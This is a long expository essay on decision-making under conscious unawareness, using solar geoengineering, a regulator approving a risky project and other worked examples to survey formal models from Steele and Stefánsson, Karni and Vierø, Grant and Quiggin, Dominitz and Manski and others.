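Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Anyone deciding whether to use it has good reason to think that some of its effects have not been identified. The most widely studied method releases reflective particles into the stratosphere. Sulphur particles lower in the atmosphere fall as acid rain within days, but in the stratosphere they typically stay up for 12 to 18 months, as Roberts explains in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (2026). Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by 0.5 degrees Celsius for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. Researchers have tested the method mostly in laboratories and computer simulations, and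 have completed only two small outdoor releases since 2008.

Solar geoengineering is the main example Steele and Stefánsson give of a choice under conscious unawareness. They suggest that a decision-maker should be open to discovering new possibilities when her action is unprecedented or her decision is unusually complex. Deployment on a scale that would counter climate change meets both conditions, and they think some side effect nobody can yet describe is bound to occur. Even so, they argue that a policymaker can compare deploying with abstaining by at least roughly estimating the expected utility of each. To do that, she needs a decision table with a place for possibilities she has not thought of, which is difficult to construct using the standard models of knowledge.

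### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent what a person knows with a state space, the set of all possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, and a person knows that an event has occurred if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether someone in such a model could be unaware of an event. They give the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants one. They propose three axioms, which in his case come to this:

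1. If he is unaware of the regulations, he does not know about them, and he does not know that he does not know.
2. He never knows that he is unaware of these particular regulations. He may well know that he has overlooked something.
3. If he is unaware of the regulations, he is also unaware of being unaware of them.

Suppose he is unaware of the regulations. By the third axiom, he is also unaware of his own unawareness. Applying the first axiom to that unawareness, he does not know the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations". But by the second axiom, this statement is true in every state. In a standard model, anything true in every state is a tautology, like "it will rain or it will not", and people know all tautologies. He therefore both knows the statement and does not know it, which is a contradiction. So in a standard model he cannot be unaware of the regulations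 or, by the same argument, of any other event.

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, fits the proof on one line. Let S be the set of all states, U(E) the states in which the person is unaware of event E, K(E) those in which he knows it, and ¬ "not". Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

The set of states in which he is unaware of E is therefore empty. Dropping the assumption that people know all tautologies does not help much. Dekel and colleagues also prove a version that assumes only that someone who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself. In that version a person can be unaware of something, but only if he is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

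They trace the problem to the two uses of states in these models. Each state is both the analyst's description of a way the world might be and the person's own. If the man has never thought of the regulations, his descriptions should leave them out, so that "the driveway is forbidden" is neither true nor false in them. Some later models therefore use several state spaces. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm has thought of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, and a buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The analyst's space covers both questions, the owner's and the buyer's cover one each, and a fourth covers neither. The model needs the fourth to represent the buyer's view as the owner understands it, because the owner knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, and the owner has not thought of the innovation himself.

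The 1998 result is narrower than its title suggests. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof requires the three axioms to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the person considers possible. They build a three-state standard model in which the axioms hold in the real state and the person knows every tautology but is still unaware of something. They also prove their own impossibility result, which assumes, among other things, that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A. They argue that this assumption fails for some kinds of awareness. Whether a standard model is adequate may therefore depend on whether being unaware means not attending to a possibility or lacking the concepts to think of it.

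Steele and Stefánsson avoid the problem by separating possibilities as a person sees them from the ways the world might objectively be. The columns of their decision table stand only for the former.

### A column for what is missing

They represent a policymaker who expects to have missed something as follows.

| | E₁ | … | Eₙ | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Outcome of deploying if E₁ | … | Outcome of deploying if Eₙ | Outcome of deploying if ?? |
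| Abstain | Outcome of abstaining if E₁ | … | Outcome of abstaining if Eₙ | Outcome of abstaining if ?? |

E₁ to Eₙ are the most specific events the decision-maker can think of, and the last column is a catch-all for anything else. The table allows for two kinds of awareness growth, which Steele and Stefánsson explain with a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat. At first she considers only whether her rent will go up. She then realises that her landlord might sell the flat, which is incompatible with everything on her list because she could no longer rent it at any price. They call this an *expansion*. When she later hears that interest rates may rise, she splits her existing possibilities into versions with and without higher rates, which they call a *refinement*.

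The catch-all allows for expansion. If the policymaker discovers an effect of the particles that is incompatible with all of E₁ to Eₙ, she can move it from the "??" column to a column of its own. The listed events allow for refinement because they are coarser than she would like. For example, one of them might be "deployment causes severe smog". She can imagine smog with everything else in nature working as before, but she may suspect that smog could also come with some further disruption she cannot describe, and this second possibility is a small catch-all inside the listed event.

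Some coarse events involve no unawareness. Dakota Gruener, whose organisation Reflective keeps a database of gaps in geoengineering science, discussed with Roberts a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. A policymaker who has heard of this disagreement can already split her events into cases with a stronger effect and cases with a weaker one. She is aware of both possibilities, though uncertain which is right.

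For Steele and Stefánsson, "??" is a subjective catch-all that covers only the contingencies the policymaker "has gotten the whiff of". They reject reading it as "everything I have missed", like the "any other contingency" that Bradley and Drechsler considered. To understand "everything else that might happen", she would need to grasp the full set of possibilities and subtract those on her list, but by assumption she cannot describe some of them. If she suspects that the particles might disturb the weather in some way that nobody has predicted, her catch-all covers that. If the real danger is in an area she has never thought to worry about, it is not in the table at all, and she is fully unaware of it while being consciously unaware of something else.

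For the same reason, Steele and Stefánsson do not put a catch-all "??" column in everyone's table. They want to describe people as they are, and a person who suspects nothing does not reason with such a column. A modeller could add one and set its probability to zero, but that would describe how the person's reasoning looks to someone wiser. The philosopher Chloé de Canson argues, by contrast, that a rational person would always give some probability to having missed something.

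### How bad the unknown would have to be

Suppose the policymaker lists two events. In E₁ the particles cool the planet much as planned, and in E₂ they also cause serious disruption. The probabilities and utilities below are illustrative, and *u* is the utility of deploying if something unlisted happens.

| | E₁ (probability 0.6) | E₂ (probability 0.3) | ?? (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | −4 | *u* |
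| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of deploying is

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) + 0.1*u* = 4.8 + 0.1*u*.

Deployment is ahead by 4.8 on the listed events, so she should abstain only if *u* is below −48. The unlisted outcome would have to be almost five times as bad as the best listed outcome is good.

We can also infer the catch-all's utility from her preferences. Suppose she says that she would deploy if she were sure that E₁ or E₂ would occur, but that all things considered she prefers to abstain. If these are her probabilities and she maximises expected utility, she must assign the catch-all a utility below −48. Steele and Stefánsson use this to show that caution about the unknown is compatible with maximising expected utility. The method fails if she suspects that every listed event has details she cannot describe, because then she has no fully specified events to compare with the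 rest.

The zero for abstaining in the last column is a strong assumption, since a warming planet may also have unforeseen effects. Her decision depends on how much worse the unforeseen effects are with the particles than without them. If abstaining had a utility of −30 in that column, its expected utility would be −3, and she would reject deployment only if *u* were below −78.

To estimate *u*, she can look at how earlier surprises turned out. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker may judge the catch-all to be bad because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. To estimate its probability, she can consider more recent testimony from the geophysicist David Keith, who told a panel in New York in September 2026 that researchers had had ample incentives for a quarter of a century to find big new risks in solar geoengineering,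 and had found very few. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that Keith was speaking of relatively small amounts of reflection, balanced between the hemispheres.

How far this should move her depends on how good the search was. Suppose it had a 90 per cent chance of finding the sort of danger she suspects, if one exists. The chance that such a danger exists and the search missed it is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The listed events keep their weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and after all the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the catch-all has a probability of about 0.011. The threshold for *u* falls to −4.8/0.01 = −480. If the search had only a 50 per cent chance of finding the danger, the threshold would be −96. If the danger would appear only after years of global deployment, the search could not have found it, and the threshold would stay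 at −48.

The last case deserves some weight, because much of the evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. Researchers are also still identifying possible risks. Geo News' *Scientists warn of new risks linked to plan to dim the Sun* (2026) reports a July warning from Rutgers University researchers that the sulphur could expose airline passengers to hazardous levels of toxic chemicals. Alan Robock, who led the research, explained that there is no rain in the stratosphere to wash the particles out. Keith may be right that significant new risks are rare, but policymakers who had not considered passengers' exposure can now add it to their list of possible events.

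### Two medicines and the utility of the unknown

So far the policymaker has supplied a probability and a utility for the catch-all. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, ask whether an observer could work out both from a person's choices. Their example is a patient choosing between two medicines for the same condition. Doctors have prescribed the old one for years, while the new one has done better in tests but might have long-term side effects that nobody has foreseen. Each medicine can lead to success, failure or "none of the above", and a state specifies what both would do, so there are nine states.

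| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine: none of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine succeeds | Fully describable | Fully describable | Partly describable |
| Old medicine fails | Fully describable | Fully describable | Partly describable |
| Old medicine: none of the above | Partly describable | Partly describable | Not describable |

Someone who has not thought of unforeseen effects would use only the four fully describable states.

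Economists infer probabilities from bets, and a bet is meaningful only if someone can settle it afterwards. Karni and Vierø can therefore promise the patient "none of the above" only in the five states where an unlisted outcome occurs, and she then receives whatever that outcome is. In the remaining states both medicines simply succeed or fail, so there would be no unlisted outcome to give her.

We can infer the patient's probabilities from bets that pay in known outcomes. If she is indifferent between a prize that she wins if one of the four describable states occurs and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of the same prize, she gives the other five states a total probability of 0.1. We can infer her utility for the unlisted outcome from bets that deliver it. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. If, in the states where something unlisted happens, she is indifferent between certain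 failure and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of success and a 25 per cent chance of the unlisted outcome, then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25*u* = 0, and her utility for the unlisted outcome is −3. Karni and Vierø call this number the "utility of the unknown".

Suppose she is sure the old medicine has no unlisted effects and gives it a 0.6 chance of success. She thinks the new one has a 0.7 chance of success, a 0.2 chance of failure and a 0.1 chance of an unlisted effect. The old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.4, so she takes the old one. If her utility of the unknown were above −1, she would take the new one.

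Her choices can also show that she suspects the new medicine might do something that is not on her list. Suppose she would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one herself. These choices would make no sense if she had only the four describable states in mind, because betting on a medicine and taking it would then give her the same outcomes in the same states.

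The main result is a representation theorem, which states that a person's preferences satisfy seven axioms if and only if she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, with a probability for each of the nine states and a utility for the unknown. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from their scale. Several of the axioms, such as transitivity, also appear in ordinary expected utility theory. One that does not requires that her attitude to the unlisted outcome be independent of what she would receive in the fully describable states.

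The theorem shows that conscious unawareness can be coherent and, in principle, measured, but it gives no guidance on what utility to assign to the unknown. A patient who assigns it −3 and one who assigns it +3 can both satisfy all seven axioms. Karni and Vierø interpret this utility as an attitude, with low values expressing fear of the unknown and high values excitement. Steele and Stefánsson say that it should rest largely on the same kind of evidence as other utilities, rather than mainly on how much someone likes surprises. Their interpretation seems better for geoengineering, because a policymaker deciding for everyone, unlike a patient deciding for herself, needs reasons that other people could assess.

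Discovering a new effect changes the list of states. If doctors identify a third outcome, each medicine has three known outcomes as well as "none of the above". There are then sixteen states, of which nine are fully describable and seven are not, up from five. The patient need not feel more ignorant, because the sense of ignorance depends on the total probability of the incompletely describable states. A further theorem shows that it shrinks if that probability falls and grows if it rises. Karni and Vierø observe that when explorers found unknown regions of the Earth, fewer were left to find, and the sense of ignorance shrank. The discoveries of atoms and of the structure of DNA answered some questions but raised so many others that the sense of ignorance grew.

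After the warning about airline passengers, the axioms allow a policymaker to think either that there is one fewer danger left to find or that, since this one took so long to come up, there are probably more. How she should revise her other probabilities after a discovery is a separate question.

### Surprises in a causal model

People often miss a danger because they misunderstand how one thing affects another. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) therefore studies decision-makers who reason with causal models, sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. In one example, a governor in India under the East India Company pays a bounty for dead cobras. The bounty works until people start breeding cobras for the money and some of the snakes escape. The governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but ends up with −5. The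 governor's model did not include breeding, so it could not explain the result.

They then consider someone who suspects that her causal model is incomplete. She gives each action *a* a probability ξ(*a*) of producing something her model cannot explain, and she gives such a surprise a value *v*\*, her best guess at what it would be worth to have her view of the world overturned. The value of an action is

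ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (expected value of *a* according to what she knows).

The second part includes the future benefit of anything she expects to learn. Leaving the future aside, suppose the governor had valued a surprise at −5 and thought that only the bounty could cause one. With a probability *p* of a surprise, the bounty would have been worth −5*p* − (1 − *p*) = −1 − 4*p*. That is worse than −2 if *p* is above 1/4, so a governor who suspected a surprise strongly enough would have dropped the scheme without thinking of snake breeders.

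For the policymaker, the formula gives the same answer as the table. If E₁ or E₂ occurs, deployment is worth 4.8/0.9, or about 5.33, on average. With a 0.1 chance of a surprise, its value is 0.1*v*\* + 0.9 × 5.33, which is negative if *v*\* is below −48. The formula can also allow for surprises from abstaining. If abstaining has a 0.05 chance of a surprise with the same value *v*\*, deployment is the worse option only if *v*\* is below −96. Using one value for every surprise is a doubtful simplification here, because unforeseen effects of the particles and of warming might differ greatly in how bad they are.

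The possibility of a surprise can also count in an action's favour, but Halpern and colleagues note that this happens only when the known prospects are poor. For example, if the policymaker expected −50 from unchecked warming and −40 from deployment, a surprise worth −20 would be better than either.

They also let the probability of a surprise change as evidence comes in. This matters because people can act on a belief in ways that never test it. In their other example, an imaginary tribe prays before every dawn because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never find out that they are wrong. A policymaker who thinks the particles are harmless would learn something by deploying them, though doing so might cause great harm. If she abstains because she fears a surprise, her fear goes untested unless research can test it without deployment.

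### Vague events and outcomes that nobody has imagined

Steele and Stefánsson largely agree that the catch-all is nothing new. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may consider "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions or swooping magpies, and she wouldn't be said to need a theory of unawareness. They accept that a catch-all differs from such events only in being more abstract, and that the same table could describe either kind of reasoning. They think this supports their approach, because if people can assign probabilities and utilities to vague events, they can do so for a catch-all too.

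They point to a difference in why the details are missing. Someone investing her pension might lump together all the disasters that would ruin every investment equally, such as a meteorite that kills everyone. She leaves out the details because they would not affect her choice, and if she came to think that they did, she could fill them in. The policymaker leaves out details because she doesn't have them, though she thinks they probably matter. This doesn't change the arithmetic, but it affects what she should do next. The investor can refine her list just by thinking, whereas the policymaker may need years of research, which gives her a reason to fund that research or to wait.

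The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) raises a more serious difficulty about decisions such as whether to have a first child. Paul argues that nobody can know what having their own child is like until they have one. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You’re Expecting* quotes Paul's conclusion that "there is no rationally acceptable value you can assign to it". If that is true of parenthood, which people can at least ask their friends about, it seems even more true of an outcome nobody has imagined. On this view, we could assign a value only to the experience of discovery itself, which would be a poor basis for a decision about the world's climate.

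Steele and Stefánsson reply with the example of a film festival. People go partly in the hope of discovering kinds of film they have never heard of, yet they have no trouble comparing this with an evening at home. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues in a related reply to Paul that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that this partial knowledge is often enough to form reasonable expectations about their value.

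These replies work better for some unknowns than for others. Paul's argument concerns what an experience is like for the person who has it, and most of what a policymaker fears from geoengineering, such as failed harvests, would be bad whether or not she knew how it felt. The festival comparison is weaker, because the festival-goer knows that she will be watching films and that she can leave. Resemblance is also a limited guide to the catch-all. Pinatubo shows roughly what a few years of dimmer sunlight do, which helps with the listed events, but the catch-all covers effects that Pinatubo did not reveal. For those, the policymaker has to rely on how badly earlier technologies have surprised people, and critics may object that any figure she takes from such a mixed record is arbitrary.

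She may not need an exact figure for the catch-all's utility. Suppose she can say only that it lies between −100 and −20. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.1, the expected utility of deployment is between −5.2 and 2.8, and she abstains if she follows the maxmin rule. If the long search for dangers has convinced her that the probability is only about 0.011, the expected utility is between roughly 4.2 and 5.1, and she can deploy without deciding where in its range the catch-all's utility lies.

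## Approving a risky project: precaution against unfavourable surprises

A policymaker who adds a catch-all to her decision table needs at least a rough probability for it. Sometimes she has good reason to expect a surprise but no basis for estimating that probability. The economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) examine this problem in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*. In their example, a regulator is considering a project that looks beneficial. She can approve it, reject it, or first pay for a study that would reveal any serious hazard she has not considered. They use her choice to defend a version of the precautionary principle, which calls for care when the science is uncertain.

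### What the regulator leaves out

Grant and Quiggin use letters for the amounts in this decision, so the numbers here are illustrative. The project brings a benefit of 10, and the study costs 1. The project carries either a low-damage hazard, with a loss of 20, or a high-damage hazard, with a loss of 300. Neither loss can occur unless she approves the project.

| What is true of the project | Probability | Result of approving it |
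|---|---|---|
| Low-damage hazard, damage occurs | 0.15 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Low-damage hazard, no damage | 0.60 | 10 |
| High-damage hazard, damage occurs | 0.05 | 10 − 300 = −290 |
| High-damage hazard, no damage | 0.20 | 10 |

The study shows which hazard the project carries, but not whether the damage will happen. The chance of damage is one in five with either hazard.

The regulator has thought only of the low-damage hazard, so her model contains just the top two rows. After she rescales their probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, approval looks worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6. She expects to approve the project whatever the study's result, so paying for the study would only reduce the value to 5.

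Someone who knew all four rows would value approval without a study at 10 − 0.15 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = −8. With the study, she has a 0.75 chance of finding the low-damage hazard and approving a project worth 6. If she finds the high-damage hazard, she should reject the project, because approving it would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 300 = −50. Studying first is therefore worth 0.75 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. The table also gives the values if the high damage is only 100.

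| Plan | High damage costs 300 | High damage costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | −8 | 2 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, and reject if the hazard is high | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The unaware regulator approves the project blind, which is the worst of the three plans when high damage costs 300. When it costs 100, blind approval is better than rejection but worse than the study. Blind approval beats rejection whenever high damage costs less than 140, and beats the study when it costs less than 70. But she can't use these thresholds, because she doesn't know that high damage is possible.

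### Learning from earlier surprises

The regulator cannot tell from her own model that something is missing from it. Grant and Quiggin (2012) show in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* that, under the standard definitions of belief and awareness, a player in a game cannot believe there is anything he is unaware of, because his beliefs depend only on the possibilities he has considered.

They think people can reach the conclusion by induction instead. On their definition, experience supports a proposition if a person believes it was true at some time in the past and does not believe it was ever false. A regulator who remembers projects that caused harm nobody had considered knows that her list was incomplete on those occasions. If applicants and colleagues regularly overlook things she knows about, she also has little reason to think that she overlooks nothing herself.

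This test is rather easy to pass. A later discovery can show that an old list was incomplete, but years without a discovery do not show that it was complete. Almost anyone making almost any decision could therefore claim inductive support for having missed something. Grant and Quiggin narrow the claim by assuming that the regulator has experience of a class of similar decisions, and that some of these brought unfavourable surprises. They also allow her to judge from experience that she understands the consequences of some actions well enough to treat her list as complete. Her conclusion then depends heavily on which decisions she counts as similar. For example, a new pesticide may look risky when compared with other pesticides but fairly safe when compared with consumer products in general.

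They hold that this reasoning supports the belief that more surprises exist without supplying a probability for them. But a record of surprises can supply one when the earlier projects resemble the new one and have been running long enough for their hazards to come to light. If 10 of the last 40 such projects turned out to have serious hazards that nobody had foreseen, 0.25 seems a sensible estimate for the next one. This method works badly for an unprecedented project, where surprises are most worrying. The regulator may then know little more than that similar work has gone wrong before.

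### The strong and modified principles

Grant and Quiggin first require a *secure rule*, a plan that is not open to surprises. In the example, this rule is to reject the project without a study, which is worth 0 whatever happens. A plan is "subject to unfavourable surprises" if induction supports the belief that some unconsidered event would make the plan do worse than the secure rule.

Whenever a secure rule exists, the *strong precautionary principle* excludes every plan subject to unfavourable surprises. It excludes blind approval. It also excludes the study, because a regulator who pays for one, finds a high-damage hazard and rejects the project ends up with −1, which is less than 0. Only rejection without a study remains. Grant and Quiggin think it somewhat perverse for a principle about poorly understood risks to forbid finding out more about them.

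Their *modified precautionary principle* allows a plan that is subject to unfavourable surprises if the regulator can add a fallback option, a way out that limits her losses when a surprise comes. Let *V* be the value of the original plan in her own model, *c*ₙ the cost of keeping the fallback available if there is no surprise, and *c*ₛ the most she can lose, compared with the secure rule, if there is one. The fallback must satisfy

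*V* − *c*ₙ > *c*ₛ.

In the example, approval looks worth 6 and the study costs 1 in either case, so the condition is 6 − 1 > 1. The regulator can check this herself because none of the three numbers depends on the hazard she has missed.

If π is the unknown probability of an unfavourable surprise, studying first is worth at least

(1 − π)(*V* − *c*ₙ) − π*c*ₛ.

When the fallback condition holds, this is positive for any π below one half. Grant and Quiggin conclude that the modified principle does better than the strong one if a surprise is less likely than not. The regulator can make that judgement at the comparative-probability level, without a number for π. In this example, π is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 1 = 3.5. One half is a cautious limit here, since the study would be worth doing for any π below five-sixths.

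The modified principle depends heavily on the quality of the study. In the model, the study always reveals a high-damage hazard if there is one. If it instead misses a fraction *m* of these hazards, and the regulator then approves the project, each miss has an expected value of −50 and studying first has an expected value of 3.5 − 12.5*m*. A study that misses more than 28 per cent of high-damage hazards is therefore worse than rejecting every project without study. An early study may well miss that many if the harm would appear only after years of use.

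### Why she cannot check the rule herself

Grant and Quiggin treat both principles as heuristics, simple rules for people who cannot analyse the whole problem. They judge a heuristic by whether it is *ecologically rational*, a term from the psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer. A heuristic is ecologically rational if it has a higher expected value, calculated over everything that could really happen, than maximising expected utility over the possibilities one has thought of. When high damage means a loss of 300, both principles pass, since their expected values of 0 and 3.5 are better than −8. When the loss is 100, the modified principle still passes, but the strong one fails because following it means giving up a project worth 2.

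To do this calculation, the regulator would need the two rows missing from her model. Within her model, the heuristic can never help, because removing options cannot raise the expected utility of the best one left. By her figures, the modified principle lowers that utility by 1 and the strong principle lowers it by 6. She can accept either loss only if she believes, on inductive grounds, that her figures leave something out.

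Grant and Quiggin suggest two reasons a regulator might still trust such a rule. She can think of it as advice from an outsider who sees the whole problem and gives her a rule she can follow, but doesn't explain everything behind it. She can also look at how the rule has performed in similar settings. But if she rejects every unfamiliar project, as the strong principle requires, she never learns which of them would have been harmless, so she can't tell from her record that she is too cautious. Studies at least show how often serious hazards turn up, which is another reason to prefer the modified principle.

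### Does the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that the precautionary principle, taken literally, is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Every course of action carries some risk of harm, so a rule against risking harm forbids them all. In Sunstein's view, people can apply the principle only by ignoring some of the risks, and ordinary risk analysis would give better results on average.

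Grant and Quiggin accept that this could happen if there were no secure rule, so they make the existence of such a rule a condition of the principle, which ensures that their regulator always has a permissible option. But this condition makes the principle much narrower, since many important decisions have no secure option. In Iceland's choice between hydropower and imported coal in 1904, for example, an official who treated coal as secure because it was familiar would have picked the option with the worse surprise. Similarly, a policymaker who abstains from solar geoengineering faces the unforeseen effects of a warming planet. In such cases the principle does not apply, and she has to compare one set of unknowns with another.

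Sunstein has since supported precaution against catastrophes. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes several versions of a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle" that he has proposed. The mildest requires regulators to consider even very unlikely catastrophes. A stricter one adds a margin of safety, which works like insurance and depends on what it costs. The strictest aims to eliminate the worst case. More recently, Sunstein has endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with guardrails. All of these approaches help only with catastrophes that someone has described.

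A different reply concerns who has to produce the evidence. Supporters usually invoke the principle in disputes between a company that wants to do something and a public body that can stop it. The Wingspread Conference, whose 1998 statement Grant and Quiggin treat as fairly representative, put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. In Grant and Quiggin's two-person version of the example, the proponent receives the benefit of 10 and pays for any study, while society bears the damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the proponent gets 10 without a study and only 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 with one, so he doesn't commission it. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, the proponent gets 0 without a study and 6.5 with one, so he commissions it.

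The burden of proof thus gets hazards investigated without the regulator having to know what they are. The model assumes a perfect study, but a real one may overlook a high-damage hazard. The proponent then receives 10 instead of nothing, and other people bear the damage. He has a strong reason to commission a study but not to make it thorough, so the regulator still has to decide who carries it out and what it should cover.

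### When unknown possibilities deserve weight

Almost any action might have terrible consequences that nobody has imagined, so a regulator needs some way to tell which projects call for special caution. The philosopher Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, proposed several criteria for recognising the serious cases:

- The action is new, so there is little experience of it.
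- Its effects have no clear limits in space or time.
- It interferes with a complex system that is in balance, such as an ecosystem.

The moth that Australia released against the prickly pear met all three criteria: it was new to the country, it could breed and spread, and it entered an ecosystem. Yet the release went well. The criteria identify decisions in which unknown effects deserve weight, but most of those effects may turn out to be harmless or not to exist. Reflective particles in the stratosphere are a more mixed case. Using them on a large scale would be new and would disturb the whole atmosphere, but they do not stay up for long, which somewhat limits how long their direct effects could last.

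Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, adds two tests for what he calls mere possibility arguments. These are arguments that an action is wrong, or right, simply because it could lead to a certain result. Such arguments can be sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to point it at his own head and pull the trigger for fun, it makes sense to warn him that it could be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. He loses almost nothing by putting it down, so that is a safe rule to follow.

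In the *test of alternative effects*, one looks for an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. Hansson imagines someone who wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because the devices might prove toxic after many years. The same devices might also cure diseases more efficiently than present treatments, so the mere possibility of harm is not enough reason to stop the research.

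The *test of alternative causes* is whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to it and people without. Hansson replies that any useful new technology is likely to have this effect, including whatever technology would receive the money instead. The possibility is therefore no reason to single out nanotechnology. The same applies to the remote chance that a decision will start a social conflict that ends in war, unless there is reason to think this more credible for one option than for the others.

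These tests work better for possibilities the regulator can name. If she fears an effect she can't describe, she can't look for an opposite effect or another cause. Hansson's 1996 criteria can still help her judge whether approval is more open to surprises than rejection. If both options are equally new, far-reaching and disruptive, the general worry about unknown effects gives her no reason to prefer either.

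### Putting limits on an undescribed loss

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, offer a way to bring the worry back into a calculation. In classical decision theory, a state is either on the list of possible states or off it. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a *degree of membership* in the list, from 0 for an impossible state up to 1. The term comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong partly to a set. They also give a degree of membership to a *residual state*, which stands for whatever the list omits.

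In their account, a degree of membership measures how far a state belongs on the list, while a probability measures how likely the state is if the truth is on the list. Degrees of membership, like Shackle's degrees of surprise, need not add up to one, so the regulator can raise the residual state's membership from 0 to 0.1 without changing the others.

Dominitz and Manski illustrate the need for a residual state with research on American monetary policy. The economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent represented the Federal Reserve as dividing its confidence among three models of the economy from the end of 1959. Two of the models did not yet exist, so Cogley and Sargent gave each a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski comment that treating both as part of a residual state at that date would have been more appropriate.

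Nobody can say what a project would be worth in a state that nobody has described. Dominitz and Manski therefore ask only for limits on how much worse the project could do there than the safe option. Let *A* be the project's advantage over the safe option in the known states, with the difference in each state multiplied by that state's membership. Let μ be the membership of the residual state, and let *l* and *h* be the smallest and largest extra loss the project could bring there. If the regulator maximises the membership-weighted sum of welfare, then

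- the project is at least as good if *A* ≥ μ*h*,
- the safe option is at least as good if *A* ≤ μ*l*, and
- the choice is undetermined if *A* lies between μ*l* and μ*h*.

Suppose the unaware regulator gives "no damage" a membership of 0.8 and "low damage" 0.2. The project's known advantage is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the residual state has a membership of 0.1 and an extra loss between 20 and 100, the weighted loss is between 2 and 10. Since 6 falls inside that range, the choice is undetermined. If the extra loss is between 80 and 100, the weighted loss is between 8 and 10, and she should reject the project. Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle as an assumption about the range of the extra loss, namely that the smallest is not negative and the largest is fairly big.

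When the choice is undetermined, she needs another rule, and one that they study is *minimax regret*. An option's regret in a state is how far its value there falls below that of the best available option, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. They multiply each regret by the state's membership. With an extra loss of 20 to 100, the project's largest weighted regret is 0.1 × 100 = 10, in the residual state. The largest for rejection is 0.8 × 10 = 8, in the state where the project would have done no damage. She therefore rejects the project, and would approve it only if the largest extra loss were below 80. The lower limit of 20 does not affect her decision, which depends on the largest extra loss that an event nobody has described could cause.

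Degrees of membership may add little when she uses the weighted sum. As Dominitz and Manski acknowledge for known states, dividing the degrees by their total turns them into ordinary probability weights without changing how the options rank. Here the total is 1.1, so the residual state has a weight of about 0.09, much like the probability of a catch-all. Degrees of membership make more difference under minimax regret, which uses no probabilities. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a degree for the residual state, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can do so and find it useful.

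### What agencies are told to do

Since 1993, US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget tells them how in Circular A-4. The office revised the circular in 2023, but in early 2025 President Trump ordered it to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. Farber's 2022 criticisms of that version therefore apply again.

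In that version, the office advises agencies that cannot put probabilities on the outcomes to present a range of plausible scenarios, along with any information that helps to judge which is most likely. It also advises them to consider more research before making a rule if the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits. Farber objects that the circular contains no advice on how to construct the scenarios or use the results, so agencies may give catastrophes little attention in their analysis.

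Farber recommends several tools but does not claim that any is best in every case. An agency could apply the weighted form of maxmin expected utility to the best and worst cases worth considering. This method is simple enough for politicians and the public to follow, and it leaves the main value judgement to officials who have to answer for it. An agency could also use Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run a computer model of each policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for the conditions in which the policy fails, redesign it and repeat the process.

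Running a model 100,000 times will not reveal a hazard that its equations cannot represent. However, Farber suggests that something may be missing when two models of a situation have completely different implications. Experts then probably do not understand how the situation works, and the truth may differ from both models. An agency that finds such a disagreement has reason not only to be uncertain about which model is right, but also to suspect that there are possibilities it has not thought of, which is conscious unawareness.

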